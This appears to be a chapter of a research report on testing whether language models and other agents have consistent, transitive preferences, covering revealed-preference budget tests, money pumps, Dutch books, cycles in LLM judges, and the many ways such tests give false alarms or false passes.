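The studies also measured choices at different moments. Chawla and colleagues sampled complete answers, after any reasoning, whereas Wasson and colleagues took first-token probabilities, before the model had written anything. First-token probabilities would miss inconsistency that arises during reasoning, when a model might think first about the victims' ages on one occasion and about who was breaking the law on another, then follow a different ranking each time.

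Three further tests would help to settle the question:

- Apply the mixture test to Chawla and colleagues' answers within each wording and order, with an allowance for sampling error.
- Compare the mixture with a rival that has one ranking but lets some pairs be harder to compare, and see which better predicts choices in new pairs. So far the mixture has only had to beat models with a single score per option and equal noise.
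- Sort a reasoning model's answers by the consideration its reasoning relies on. If the model really switches between rankings, the answers in each group should fit one ranking much better than the pooled answers do. Chawla and colleagues suggest analysing reasoning in a similar way, or looking for the rankings in the model's internal activity.

So far, there is good evidence that a single score with equal noise doesn't explain models' inconsistent judgments. This is only weak evidence that one model contains several rankings, because hard comparisons, correlated errors and patchy knowledge could produce much of the same pattern.

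### Cycles in automated judges

Developers often have one language model judge the answers of others, and these judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested this by asking three models which of two long answers to a question was better. Each model made every comparison three times at a temperature of zero, and its majority verdict counted. The rate of transitivity violations was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

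These rates are not directly comparable with a share of all triples, because Jahan and colleagues count a case as testable only if the first two verdicts form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. A judge that answered at random would break transitivity in half of testable cases, but in a quarter of all triples. If the rates are shares of testable cases, and each answer is equally likely to be the middle link, they correspond to cycles in about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triples. The automated judge in *JEV versus LLMs* did about as well as GPT-4o. GPT-4o, Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash are now old, so their rates are a poor guide to current judges.

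The order of the answers may have caused some of these cycles. When Jahan and colleagues swapped the two answers, agreement with human verdicts fell by about two percentage points for Gemini and Llama but barely changed for GPT-4o, which also had the fewest cycles. Three models are too few to establish a link between order sensitivity and cycles, and a small change in overall accuracy can hide many individual reversals. Length also mattered, since GPT-4o had chosen the longer answer in 248 of the 419 cases where it disagreed with people. A judge that weighs length against accuracy and clarity could have a real cycle, like the assistant comparing laptops on three criteria.

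Even a few cycles can affect a leaderboard. Suppose a judge prefers model A's answers to B's, B's to C's and C's to A's, and a developer ranks models by how they do against a fixed baseline. A comes first if the baseline is B, but last if it is C. Chawla and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xu and others that found this dependence in practice. Comparing every model with every other removes the arbitrary choice of baseline, but it cannot turn a real cycle into a ranking.

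Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) model cycles explicitly in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. They predict which of two answers people will prefer by adding a cyclic term to the difference between the answers' scores. They built the method for human preferences, but a tester could fit it to a judge's verdicts to estimate how much of the pattern no ranking can capture.

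## What do budgets, bets and trades reveal?

A tester can also look for inconsistent preferences in how an agent spends, trades and bets. A budget question can reveal more than a choice between two options, because an agent that buys one basket of goods passes up every other basket it could have afforded. Trades and bets show how much money an inconsistency could cost the agent. But losses are an unreliable sign of cyclic preferences, because an agent can have such preferences without losing money, or lose money for other reasons.

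### Contradictory shopping baskets

Suppose the purchasing assistant orders office supplies on two days. On Monday, pens and notepads cost €1 each, and it spends €100 on 10 pens and 90 notepads. On Tuesday, pens cost €2 and notepads still cost €1, and it spends €190 on 91 pens and 8 notepads.

Tuesday's basket would have cost €99 on Monday. The assistant could have bought it and had a euro left for another pen, so if it always prefers more to less, it must strictly prefer Monday's basket. But Monday's basket would have cost €110 on Tuesday, €80 less than the assistant spent. By the same reasoning, it must also strictly prefer Tuesday's basket, and no ranking can put each basket above the other.

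The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those across longer chains of choices. If an agent chooses basket x when it could have afforded y, it reveals that it likes x at least as much as y. If it also chooses y when it could have afforded z, it reveals that it likes x at least as much as z. An agent violates GARP if its choices reveal, directly or through a chain, that it likes x at least as much as z, but it chooses z when x was strictly cheaper.

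By Afriat's theorem, which Andrews proposes as a basis for testing language models, choices satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function that rises with the amounts of the goods explains them all. Checking this doesn't require guessing the function. It is enough to find a number u_t for each basket and a positive number λ_t for each day, roughly the value of an extra euro, such that for every two days s and t

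u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t (p_t·x_s − p_t·x_t),

where p_t·x_s is what day s's basket would cost at day t's prices. For the office supplies, this requires u_2 − u_1 ≤ −λ_1 and u_1 − u_2 ≤ −80λ_2. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −λ_1 − 80λ_2, which is impossible because both λs are positive.

The assumption that the agent wants more is essential. An agent that was indifferent between all baskets could buy anything without contradicting itself.

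### Measuring the size of a contradiction

GARP either holds or fails, so economists use indices to measure how badly it fails. To compute the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), they shrink the budgets used in the comparisons until the contradiction disappears. At level e, a choice counts as evidence against another basket only if that basket would have cost at most e times what the agent spent. The index is the largest e at which the choices satisfy GARP, or the limit of such values if there is no largest one. For the office supplies, it is 0.99. Just below that level, Monday's choice no longer counts against Tuesday's basket, which breaks the cycle.

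The money pump index measures how much a trader could extract. Imagine a trader who can buy at either day's prices. They buy Tuesday's basket at Monday's prices for €99 and Monday's basket at Tuesday's prices for €110, then sell them to the assistant for the €190 and €100 it was willing to pay. The profit is €81 on €290 of spending, or 28%. For a cycle of n choices, the index is

Σ (p_t·x_t − p_t·x_{t+1}) / Σ p_t·x_t,

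where the choice after the last one is the first. If there are several cycles, versions of the index differ in how they combine them.

Adding a pen or two to Tuesday's basket shows what each index misses:

| Tuesday's basket | Its cost on Monday | GARP | CCEI | Money pump index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 pens, 8 notepads | €99 | fails | 0.99 | 28% |
| 92 pens, 8 notepads | €100 | fails | 1 | 28% |
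| 93 pens, 8 notepads | €101 | holds | 1 | 0% |

The CCEI depends only on the weakest link in the cycle, so it can be close to 1 even when the other choices in the cycle waste a lot of money. It misses the violation in the second row entirely, because Tuesday's basket would have cost exactly what the assistant spent on Monday, and shrinking that budget by any amount removes the comparison. Andrews proves that such ties have zero probability if the tester draws prices at random from a continuous range, the agent spends its whole budget, and each choice depends only on the prices and income in that question.

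The money pump index is positive whenever GARP fails, but a small change in behaviour can produce a large change in the score. Between the second and third rows, it falls from 28% to zero because of a single pen. This makes the index awkward as a training signal.

### The budget test of GPT-3.5

In 2023, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets in decisions about risk, time, sharing with others and food. Andrews reports that its average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. The model is very old, and the test was easier to pass than the score suggests.

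One reason is that a few budgets give an agent little opportunity to contradict itself. An agent that divides its money between pens and notepads at random would violate GARP with the budgets of €100 and €190 only if it bought fewer than 90 pens on Monday (a 90% chance) and more than 90 on Tuesday, when it can afford at most 95 (about a 5% chance). It would therefore pass more than 95% of the time. Even with the best-chosen pair of budgets for two goods, it would fail less than a quarter of the time. More budgets create more opportunities for contradiction, and Andrews accepts that Chen and colleagues had enough for their purposes.

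An agent can also get a perfect score by following a simple habit, however many budgets it faces. If it always spends half its money on pens and half on notepads, it acts as if it were maximising the number of pens times the number of notepads, so it will never violate GARP, even if it has no interest in pens or notepads.

The test is also unsuitable for finding longer cycles because it uses only two goods. With two goods, any set of choices that violates GARP includes a pair that contradict each other directly, like Monday's and Tuesday's. There must be at least three goods for an agent's choices to reveal a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A without any two choices contradicting each other. Andrews recommends richer tests, which are cheap to run on language models.

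Two other studies that Andrews cites suggest that the 2023 result may not generalise. Wen (2025) found that assigning a model a role, such as "biotechnology expert" or "economist", substantially reduced how well its choices satisfied GARP. Seror (2024) applied the method to moral preferences and found that choices varied between models. Companies usually assign deployed agents a role, so a purchasing assistant should be tested in the role it will have at work.

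### How a money pump works

Trades can exploit a cycle more directly. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells an example from 1955 in which a university dean has three contracts on his desk:

- A is a full professorship at $5,000.
- B is an associate professorship at $5,500.
- C is an assistant professorship at $6,000.

The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the more prestigious post pays only slightly less. But they prefer C to A, because the difference in pay is now large enough to matter more. They already have an offer of contract A. The dean then proposes three swaps:

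1. The candidate gives up A and pays $20 for C.
2. They give up C and pay $20 for B.
3. They give up B and pay $20 for A.

The candidate has the original contract again and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start over.

If the cycle includes an indifference, the dean has to add a small bonus. Suppose the candidate still prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between A and C. They won't pay for the first swap, from A to C, so the dean offers C plus $1. If they are truly indifferent, the extra dollar should be enough for them to accept. The other two swaps bring in $40, so the dean still makes $39 per round. Gustafsson gets the same result by attaching a small cost to one of the options.

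The repair assumes that anyone indifferent between A and C will prefer C plus a dollar to A, which is close to assuming transitivity. Gustafsson therefore gives another argument, in which the contracts are prizes in gambles. Three gambles pay A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B in states 1, 2 and 3. The first gamble is better than the second in state 1, where it pays A instead of B, and at least as good in the other two states. Likewise, the second is better than the third, and the third is better than the first. An agent that prefers whichever gamble is better in one state and no worse in the others therefore has a cycle of strict preferences.

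A pump also needs a fee small enough for the agent to accept. Gustafsson argues that anyone who strictly prefers one option to another must prefer it by some margin, and so should pay something for it. *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* replies that arbitrarily small payments may not exist. If even the smallest possible payment is too much, the agent will go round the cycle for free forever but never pay, so nobody can profit from its preferences even though they are still cyclic.

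### Escaping the pump without losing the cycle

A candidate who knows all three offers in advance can escape by working backwards. They can see that if they accept B, they will then buy back A. So the second swap is a choice between keeping C and paying to end up with A, and they prefer to keep C. They pay $20 for C and stop, with a contract they prefer to the one they started with.

Gustafsson shows how to exploit a candidate who looks ahead. The dean first offers to leave them alone with contract A if they pay him $20. If they refuse, he will offer to swap A for B for free. If they refuse that too, he will offer to swap A for C, also for free. The meeting ends as soon as they accept an offer.

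The candidate again works backwards. At the last step they would take C, since they prefer it to A. The second step is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. So the first step is a choice between ending up with B and paying $20 to keep A. They prefer A to B by more than $20, so they pay for a contract they could have kept for free.

This second pump doesn't work on a candidate who judges each offer by itself. They refuse to pay for a contract they already have, refuse B because they prefer A, and then accept C without paying anything. Other candidates escape both pumps by following a rule never to take a contract they like less than one they have turned down. With the same cyclic preferences, the three kinds of candidate end up as follows:

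| How the candidate decides | Three paid swaps | Offer to pay at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each offer by itself | has A, $60 poorer | has C, nothing paid |
| Looks ahead | has C, $20 paid | has A, $20 poorer |
| Never takes what they like less than something they turned down | has C, $20 paid | has A, nothing paid |

In the first pump, the rule stops the candidate from taking B, because they have already given up A. In the second, it stops them from taking C at the last step, because they have just turned down B.

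Gustafsson thinks such rules are irrational. When the dean finally offers C, contract B is no longer available, so Gustafsson sees no reason why having refused B should stop the candidate from taking something they prefer to A. He treats the missed opportunity as a sunk cost. Even if he is right, an agent may still follow the rule, and a tester then can't learn anything from its losses about its pairwise preferences, including whether they form a cycle. Loomes and Sugden's defence of regret theory relies on a similar escape.

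The rule also protects agents with gaps in their preferences. In another of Gustafsson's examples, someone cannot compare an apple with an orange, even if the apple is made slightly worse. They might swap the apple for the orange, then pay 10 cents to swap back. Neither swap goes against a preference, but they end up with the same apple and 10 cents less. Someone who remembers that they could have kept the apple for free can refuse the second swap, although they still have no preference between the two fruits.

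A language model can look ahead or remember what it turned down only if the offers are in the same conversation or someone supplies the history. The same model, with the same pairwise preferences, could therefore lose money when the offers arrive in separate conversations but not when they arrive in one.

*There are no coherence theorems* similarly notes that exploitation isn't part of the theorem that derives expected utility from a set of axioms. Showing that an agent that violates the axioms can be exploited takes a separate money-pump argument, with its own assumptions about what the agent knows and how it decides.

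### Losing money without a cycle

A consistent agent can also lose money to a pump. If the purchasing assistant ranks laptops A over B over C, one mistake can lead it to pay for all three swaps and end up with the laptop it started with, just as one mistake can make its pairwise choices look cyclic.

One successful pump therefore proves little, especially if the seller can repeat an offer until the assistant accepts. An assistant that errs on 10% of offers has an 88% chance of accepting C for A at least once in 20 offers. A report on a pump should state how many offers the assistant received, including those it refused.

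An agent may also accept offers because it wants to be helpful or because it ignores small fees. Offering the trades in reverse can reveal this. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay to trade A for C, C for B and B for A, but should refuse every reverse trade. An agent that accepts every offer will pay in both directions.

What the agent knows also matters. Gustafsson requires that it know the whole sequence of offers in advance, because losing to someone with more information need not be a sign of irrationality. A purchasing assistant that pays to swap A for C may have acted sensibly if it could not have known that the seller would offer B next.

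### Pumps against language models

Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025), in *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*, examined how to exploit language models in this way. According to Andrews, they observed that a trader could exploit intransitive preferences with money pumps and incoherent probabilities with sets of bets. They also proposed repairing the models' outputs after generation. Such a repair could protect a company from losses without changing how the model answers. If a money pump failed against the finished product, that would then be evidence only about the product, not the model inside it.

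*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* makes the much stronger claim that any system that works by predicting the next word is guaranteed to have intransitive preferences when prompted to choose between actions, and can therefore be money-pumped. But a guarantee that violations exist would not show how common they are. In the portfolio experiment, for example, several models had no cycles among the triples that counted. Whether a seller could profit from a given model depends on how easily they could find a cycle, whether the model would pay to trade around it, and what information it retains between offers.

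### When the beliefs are at fault

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Rabinowicz distinguishes Dutch books, which exploit beliefs that violate the laws of probability, from money pumps, which exploit cyclic preferences.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives a simple example. Exactly one of two events will happen, and an agent assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. It should be willing to pay up to €0.60 for a contract that pays €1 if the first event happens, and up to €0.50 for a similar contract on the second. If it buys both at those prices, it pays €1.10 and gets back €1 whichever event happens.

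This agent need not have cyclic preferences. It might score every contract by multiplying its stated probability by the payout and subtracting the price, then always prefer the higher score, which makes its ranking of individual contracts transitive. The mistake is in the probabilities, which add up to more than 1. Its preferences contradict each other only if it also values the two contracts as a package, recognises that the package always pays €1, and refuses to pay €1.10 for it. It would then accept a purchase described as two separate contracts but refuse the same purchase described as a package.

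Bruno de Finetti proved that stated probabilities are open to a Dutch book exactly when no probability distribution fits them. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used this result to test 15 models. They gave each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked, in separate sessions, for the probability that the next return would fall in various ranges. They then calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked.

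In one particularly incoherent set of answers, the model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, and 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1. These add up to 0.7833, but the model assigned 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. A bettor who staked a third of a unit on each of the two narrow ranges and a third against the wide one would make about 0.011 whatever the stock did.

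The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. In further tests, irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B's answers less coherent. One of the most damaging remarks came from a user who claimed to know little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70%. 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs, so random variation was not the main cause. When the model gave all 14 probabilities in one response, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero.

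These results show that a model can contradict itself across separate sessions even when it doesn't within a single answer. They are not evidence of cyclic preferences, because none of the questions asked what the model preferred. But an agent may similarly fall for a money pump only when it sees one offer at a time. Better calculation may also make models more consistent. Filbry and colleagues found that models generally violated the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, but did much better when they could reason and run code.

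Beliefs and preferences can also fail to fit together. Suppose an agent must spend its whole budget on tickets that pay €1 if tomorrow is rainy and tickets that pay €1 if it is dry:

| Budget | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €6 | €0.80 | €0.40 | 6 | 3 |
| €60 | €0.40 | €0.80 | 30 | 60 |

These choices satisfy GARP, because the second basket would have cost €48 at the first prices, more than the €6 available. A utility function over baskets of tickets can therefore explain them. But suppose the agent maximises expected utility and values each extra euro no more than the last. Buying more rain tickets at twice the price then implies that it thinks rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. Its second choice implies that it thinks dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain, so no single belief about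 the weather can explain both choices.

Echenique and Saito (2015) found the exact condition under which one belief and one utility function of this kind can explain such choices. Andrews proposes applying this condition to language models, and writes that nobody appears to have done so yet.

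## When do these tests give the wrong verdict?

A transitivity test can raise a false alarm, finding a cycle in the choices of an agent whose preferences have none. It can also give a false pass to an agent that has inconsistent preferences, or no preferences about the options at all. Random error is the most familiar source of false alarms. Several other sources can produce the same cycle every time, so repeating the questions will not expose them.

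### Options described too coarsely

Suppose the purchasing assistant always picks the faster of two laptops. It picks a fast black laptop over a slow silver one, a fast silver one over a slow white one, and a fast white one over a slow black one. A tester who recorded only the colours would conclude that the assistant prefers black to silver, silver to white and white to black.

Testers are more likely to overlook what the agent turned down than to forget about speed. An assistant that has to justify its purchases to an auditor may consider buying B when the cheaper A was available worse than buying B when the only alternative was the more expensive C. Its three choices then involve six options instead of three, so they no longer form a cycle. The defence of regret aversion uses the same reasoning.

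A tester can always explain away intransitive choices by redescribing the options. Kirchsteiger and Puppe (1996), in *Intransitive Choices Based on Transitive Preferences*, cite a result by the economist Paul Anand that any intransitive behaviour has a transitive description, and any transitive behaviour an intransitive one. Anand concluded that transitivity is "a matter of language, not of behaviour". If a tester may redefine the options after seeing the choices, even an agent that repeatedly pays to go from A to C to B and back to A counts as consistent, because it may value the switching itself.

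Philosophers disagree about how to respond to apparently intransitive preferences. Donald Davidson compared preference with length. If "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what a number for length measured, so he thought we should try hard to interpret both "longer than" and "preferred to" as transitive. Anand replied that a low-ranked sports team may have just the right players to beat the top one, and nobody thinks that result needs reinterpreting. John Broome defended transitivity as a matter of logic, and Anand replied that this assumes preferences stay the same when options are added or removed. Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, retells this exchange and argues that no single true theory of rationality can settle it. He thinks whether to assume transitivity depends on what a model is for.

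Testers usually want to know whether an agent's choices in one situation help to predict its choices in another. If a description treats the options in every menu as new, the tester can't use choices from one menu to predict choices from the next, which is a good reason to keep descriptions coarse. Kirchsteiger and Puppe add that when transitivity is the question, nobody should judge a description by whether it makes the behaviour transitive. The tester should therefore settle on a description before asking the agent any questions.

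The tester can also check a proposed redescription, because it removes the cycle only if the assistant cares, for at least one laptop, which rival it turned down. To see why, write A/B for "A, having refused B". The assistant chooses A/B over B/A, B/C over C/B, and C/A over A/C. If it doesn't care what it refused, it is indifferent between B/A and B/C, between C/B and C/A, and between A/C and A/B, so the six options form a cycle again. To test whether it cares, the tester can tell it that it will get B in any case, and let it pay a euro to decide whether the records show A or C as the rejected alternative. The assistant with the auditor should be willing to pay. An assistant that doesn't care which rival it rejected, for any of the three laptops, has a cycle under the finer description too.

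### Menus that carry information

Kirchsteiger and Puppe adapt a story from Luce and Raiffa in which a traveller eats in three unfamiliar restaurants.

| Menu | Her choice | What she expects of the steak |
|---|---|---|
| Salmon $2.50, steak $4.00 | salmon | poor |
| Salmon $2.50, frog legs $4.50 | frog legs | (not on the menu) |
| Steak $4.00, frog legs $4.50 | steak | good |

A diner takes frog legs on the menu as a sign of a good kitchen. Her ranking, from best to worst, is good steak, frog legs, salmon, poor steak, and she follows it every night. An observer who records only "steak" will see her choose salmon over steak, steak over frog legs, and frog legs over salmon. Inspecting the steaks might not explain this, since her choices depend on what she believed about them and the steaks could be identical.

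Language models may be especially prone to inferring an option's quality from the other options on the menu, because in a fresh conversation the menu is almost the only information they have. For example, a model may assume that a refurbished laptop comes from a specialist dealer when it is listed with a workstation, but that it is leftover stock when it is listed with a toy tablet.

Very small differences in belief can make an agent's choices cycle. Suppose an agent is unsure of the quality of three options, and therefore of which ranking it should follow. It chooses from each pair using only its beliefs when it sees that pair, and if it is certain that one option is better, it takes that one. Kirchsteiger and Puppe prove that any such rule with a fixed way of breaking ties produces a cycle under some beliefs, and that the differences in these beliefs from pair to pair can be arbitrarily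 small.

One of their rules, for example, is to follow whichever ranking is most probable. Suppose the assistant considers three rankings possible: ABC, BCA and CAB. When it sees A and B, it gives ABC a probability of 34% and the others 33% each, so it takes A. When it sees B and C, it gives BCA the 34% and takes B. When it sees C and A, it gives CAB the 34% and takes C. Shifts of one percentage point in its beliefs have produced a cycle. If its beliefs had been the same each time, it would have followed one ranking throughout.

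Kirchsteiger and Puppe conclude that transitivity is questionable as a condition on observed behaviour wherever menus might carry information. That goes further than their theorem, which shows that such beliefs exist but not that an agent is likely to have them. A second theorem shows that for slightly more sensible rules the beliefs fill a region rather than isolated points, but the region may be tiny.

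The proof identifies a belief at which the agent is on the verge of switching between A and B, and also between B and C. If the agent would take C over A, tiny changes in belief that tip it towards A in the first pair and B in the second complete a cycle. If it would take A over C, the opposite changes complete the reverse cycle. For an agent that maximises expected utility, being on the verge in both pairs means that all three options are worth the same to it. Tiny differences in belief can therefore produce cycles only among near-ties, so a cycle that persists when the tester raises the price of each chosen laptop by €20 needs another explanation.

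Large differences in belief, like the traveller's, would still produce a cycle at the higher prices. To detect them, the tester can describe all three laptops in every question, with the same dealer and test results, and then say which two are in stock. If the cycle disappears, the assistant was probably inferring something from which laptops were offered.

### Agents that change between questions

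Someone may prefer lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee right after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, use this example to show that preferences need to be consistent only while the chooser's state stays the same. They suspected that some reports of irrational animals had ignored changes in state, which can arise because animals have to learn about food by eating it.

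Researchers tested starlings for a related inconsistency, in which adding an inferior option changes the preference between two others. One of the two main options gave more food after a longer delay, and the other gave less food sooner. The inferior option differed between treatments, which left the birds with different amounts of food overall. Birds that had eaten less tended to favour the larger, slower meal more strongly, which looked like an effect of the inferior option. When the researchers gave other birds extra food to even out the difference, they detected no effect. They could also shift the preference by changing food intake with no inferior option present. Each group had only six birds, so failing to detect an effect is weak evidence by itself, but the shift without an inferior option makes it convincing that food intake was the cause.

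A change of state can also make choices noisier without changing the ranking. In Yamada (2017), *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, six marmosets chose between pairs of five foods. When the monkeys were sated, 15.8% of triples were cyclic, compared with 5.4% when they were hungry and the 25% that random choice would give. How often each monkey chose each food did not change significantly. If errors were equally likely in every comparison, error rates of about 20% when sated and 6% when hungry would produce these figures. Yamada suggests that the monkeys may have been exploring when sated and using what they already knew when hungry.

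Some preference cycles in animals have survived closer checks. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, nematode worms preferred the odour trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers report that pooling worms with different rankings did not cause this cycle.

Many reinforcement-learning agents explore by design, which can make consistent preferences look intransitive. An agent that picks at random in 20% of its choices between two options will take the worse one 10% of the time. If it compares three options in pairs, its answers will form a cycle 9% of the time. Switching exploration off and freezing the agent's weights removes the problem.

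Memory can produce a cycle without any randomness. Suppose the assistant ranks A over B over C, but the company wants a variety of machines, so it never buys the same laptop twice. The order of the questions then decides what the tester sees:

| Order of questions | Purchases | Apparent cycle |
|---|---|---|
| A or B? B or C? C or A? | A, B, C | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| C or A? A or B? B or C? | A, B, C | A over C, C over B, B over A |

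A test can find a cycle that reverses when the questions are asked in a different order, even though the agent's ranking is the same. A cycle in the preferences themselves would not change with the order of the questions, and it would still appear if each question started a new conversation.

### Learners that chase each other

Two learners play rock-paper-scissors repeatedly, and each plays a move more often when that move has been doing well. If the first drifts towards rock, the second shifts to paper. The first then moves to scissors, the second to rock, the first to paper, and so on. The first player's log shows it giving up rock for scissors, scissors for paper and paper for rock. Someone who read each switch as a preference would report a cycle, but the player has always preferred winning to drawing and drawing to losing.

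This need not be temporary. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied a broad family of learning rules in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. They proved that almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

For one standard rule, the reason takes only a few lines. Let p be the first player's probabilities for the three moves and q the second player's. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and V is the first player's current average payoff. Under the rule, the logarithm of each probability grows at a rate equal to that move's payoff minus the player's average:

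d(ln p_i)/dt = payoff_i − V.

Against any opponent, the payoffs of rock, paper and scissors add up to zero, because one of them wins, one loses and one draws against each move. So ln p_R + ln p_P + ln p_S changes at the rate −3V. The second player's average is −V, so the same sum for q changes at the rate +3V. The two cancel, and the product

p_R × p_P × p_S × q_R × q_P × q_S

never changes. It has its largest possible value, 1/729, when both players use each move a third of the time. If they start anywhere else, they can never settle at that balance, and neither can give up a move completely, because the product would fall to zero. They have to keep circling.

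The argument treats learning as continuous, but real algorithms take separate steps. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) extends the result to a large class of games in which players adjust parameters by following gradients, as in neural network training. One example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the parameters affect the moves only through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in neural networks.

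The tester can expose this false alarm by fixing the opponent's strategy. If the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, paper wins 50% of rounds and loses 25%, rock wins as often as it loses, and scissors wins 25% and loses 50%. A learner whose goal is to win should switch to paper and stay there. Edward uses the term "external cyclicity" for cases like that of the princess and the boxing princes, where the criterion is fixed and the cycle comes from the world. Rock-paper-scissors has the same structure, with learning added.

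### Ties decided by position

An assistant with no preference between two laptops still has to answer. If it always picks the one listed first, pooling equal numbers of answers from both orders gives an exact tie. If the tester randomises the order instead, or the assistant occasionally picks the second, small majorities will appear by chance, and across several pairs these can form a cycle.

The order in which options appear can decide a large share of answers. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed experiments by Laurito and colleagues in which language models compared two descriptions of the same product, paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. Each pair appeared in both orders. Across 27 runs, position rather than content decided between 8% and 84% of items, with a median of 40%. The favoured position varied between runs, with models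 choosing the first text 92% of the time in one run and 11% in another.

Those models, which include GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1, are old, but the problem remains. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) finds that most of the models it tested strongly favour early options in lists of 160, and that similar trends persist when the researchers reverse the index numbers. The tester therefore has to change the order of the options, not just their labels.

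Position can cause trouble even when the agent has a firm ranking. Suppose the assistant ranks A over B over C and follows the ranking whenever position doesn't decide for it. Position pulls every pooled figure towards one half, but more for some pairs than for others:

| Pair | Decided by position | Pooled share for the better laptop |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10% | 95% |
| B and C | 10% | 95% |
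| A and C | 70% | 65% |

These figures violate strong stochastic transitivity, because 65% is less than 95%. They also violate the triangle inequality, because 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.65 = 1.25, which is more than 1. Yet if the tester counts only the answers based on content, the assistant picks the better laptop every time. Żatuchin's data contain a similar distortion. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over human ones 63% of the time overall, but 83% of the time when its choice was based on content.

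Asking every question in both orders lets the tester separate answers that depend on the order of the options from answers that don't. The order-dependent answers are still worth reporting, because they show where the agent's preferences are weak or missing.

Controlling for position does not remove every inconsistency, as Chawla and colleagues found.

### Rules that pass without weighing anything

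An agent can falsely pass if the test averages away its contradictions or offers too few budgets to reveal any. It can also falsely pass if its answers are transitive, but for the wrong reason.

An agent that always takes the option with the larger number will never produce a cycle. On Tversky's gambles, it might go by the dollar amounts and rank all five consistently without considering the chances of winning. Comparing laptops by weight, it will choose a 1.4 kg one over a 1.25 kg one. If the tester writes the second weight as 1,250 g, it will switch. Its preferences are therefore inconsistent, but a tester who uses only one notation will not detect this.

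Alphabetical order is another such rule. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) examines biases in language models' comparisons, including those from position and alphabetical order. It suggests that asking "Which item would you select first?" instead of "Which item do you prefer?" might strengthen a bias towards names that come earlier in the alphabet. Suppose three laptops are called Aster, Birch and Cedar. The assistant might rank them in that order when asked which it would select first, but put Cedar on top because of its battery when asked which it prefers. Both rankings are transitive, so the assistant would pass a transitivity test with either wording.

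To detect this, the tester has to compare the rankings across wordings, because counting cycles within each wording will miss it. The tester also has to swap the names between laptops to see whether the ranking depends on the name or the machine. In the portfolio experiments, a compact list similarly almost eliminated one Llama model's aversion to risk.

### When one ranking fits most choices

A ranking can also predict an agent's choices well without ruling out cycles. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross, and retrained many of them on a second object. They then tested the agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, using 100 random mazes for each pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first, if either. Training had not taught the agents how to choose between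 most of these objects, so their choices could have been erratic.

The researchers scored each object using three quarters of the pairs, then used the scores to predict the favourite in the rest. The predictions were correct for 89.7% of those remaining pairs, excluding pairs where the two objects were within ten percentage points of each other.

Brown and Young conclude that the agents' preferences are approximately coherent, which seems fair, but they do not report the number of cycles. If the wrong predictions were all real departures from a ranking, scattered at random, about 9% of triples would be cyclic, but if they came from imprecise scores, there might be no cycles. Leaving out near-ties also removes the pairs where cycles are most likely.

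Another of Brown and Young's figures suggests that a score for each object doesn't fully account for the agents' choices. They measured the mismatch between predicted and observed frequencies with the KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. Treating all outcomes as equally likely gave 0.368, and the best set of scores for each agent gave 0.092. If those scores were exactly right, chance variation over 100 mazes should leave a mismatch of only about 0.01. The rest could reflect cycles, or pairs of objects that the agents found hard to tell apart. Brown and Young have published their data, so others can count the cycles.

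The experiments provide even less evidence about whether choices depended on context, because each figure is an average over many mazes. An agent that always went to the nearer object would reach each one about half the time, so it would look indifferent between them.

Retraining also changed what the agents pursued without erasing what they had learned. One agent, trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross, sought crosses but also still sought blue objects and diamonds. A tester who combined choices from before and after retraining could therefore find a cycle in an agent that had a transitive ranking at each stage.

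### Items the model has met before

A model that recognises Tversky's gambles from its training data might choose consistently among them, but choose in a cycle when it faces the same trade-off in a work task. This is a conjecture, but a tester can check it by disguising the gambles. For example, five suppliers could offer chances of 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13 in 31 of saving the company €740, €703, €666, €629 and €592, respectively. As in the original, each step gives up a little money for a slightly better chance, and the average payoff rises. If the model is consistent on the original gambles but not on the disguised ones, its consistency on the originals did not come from stable preferences.

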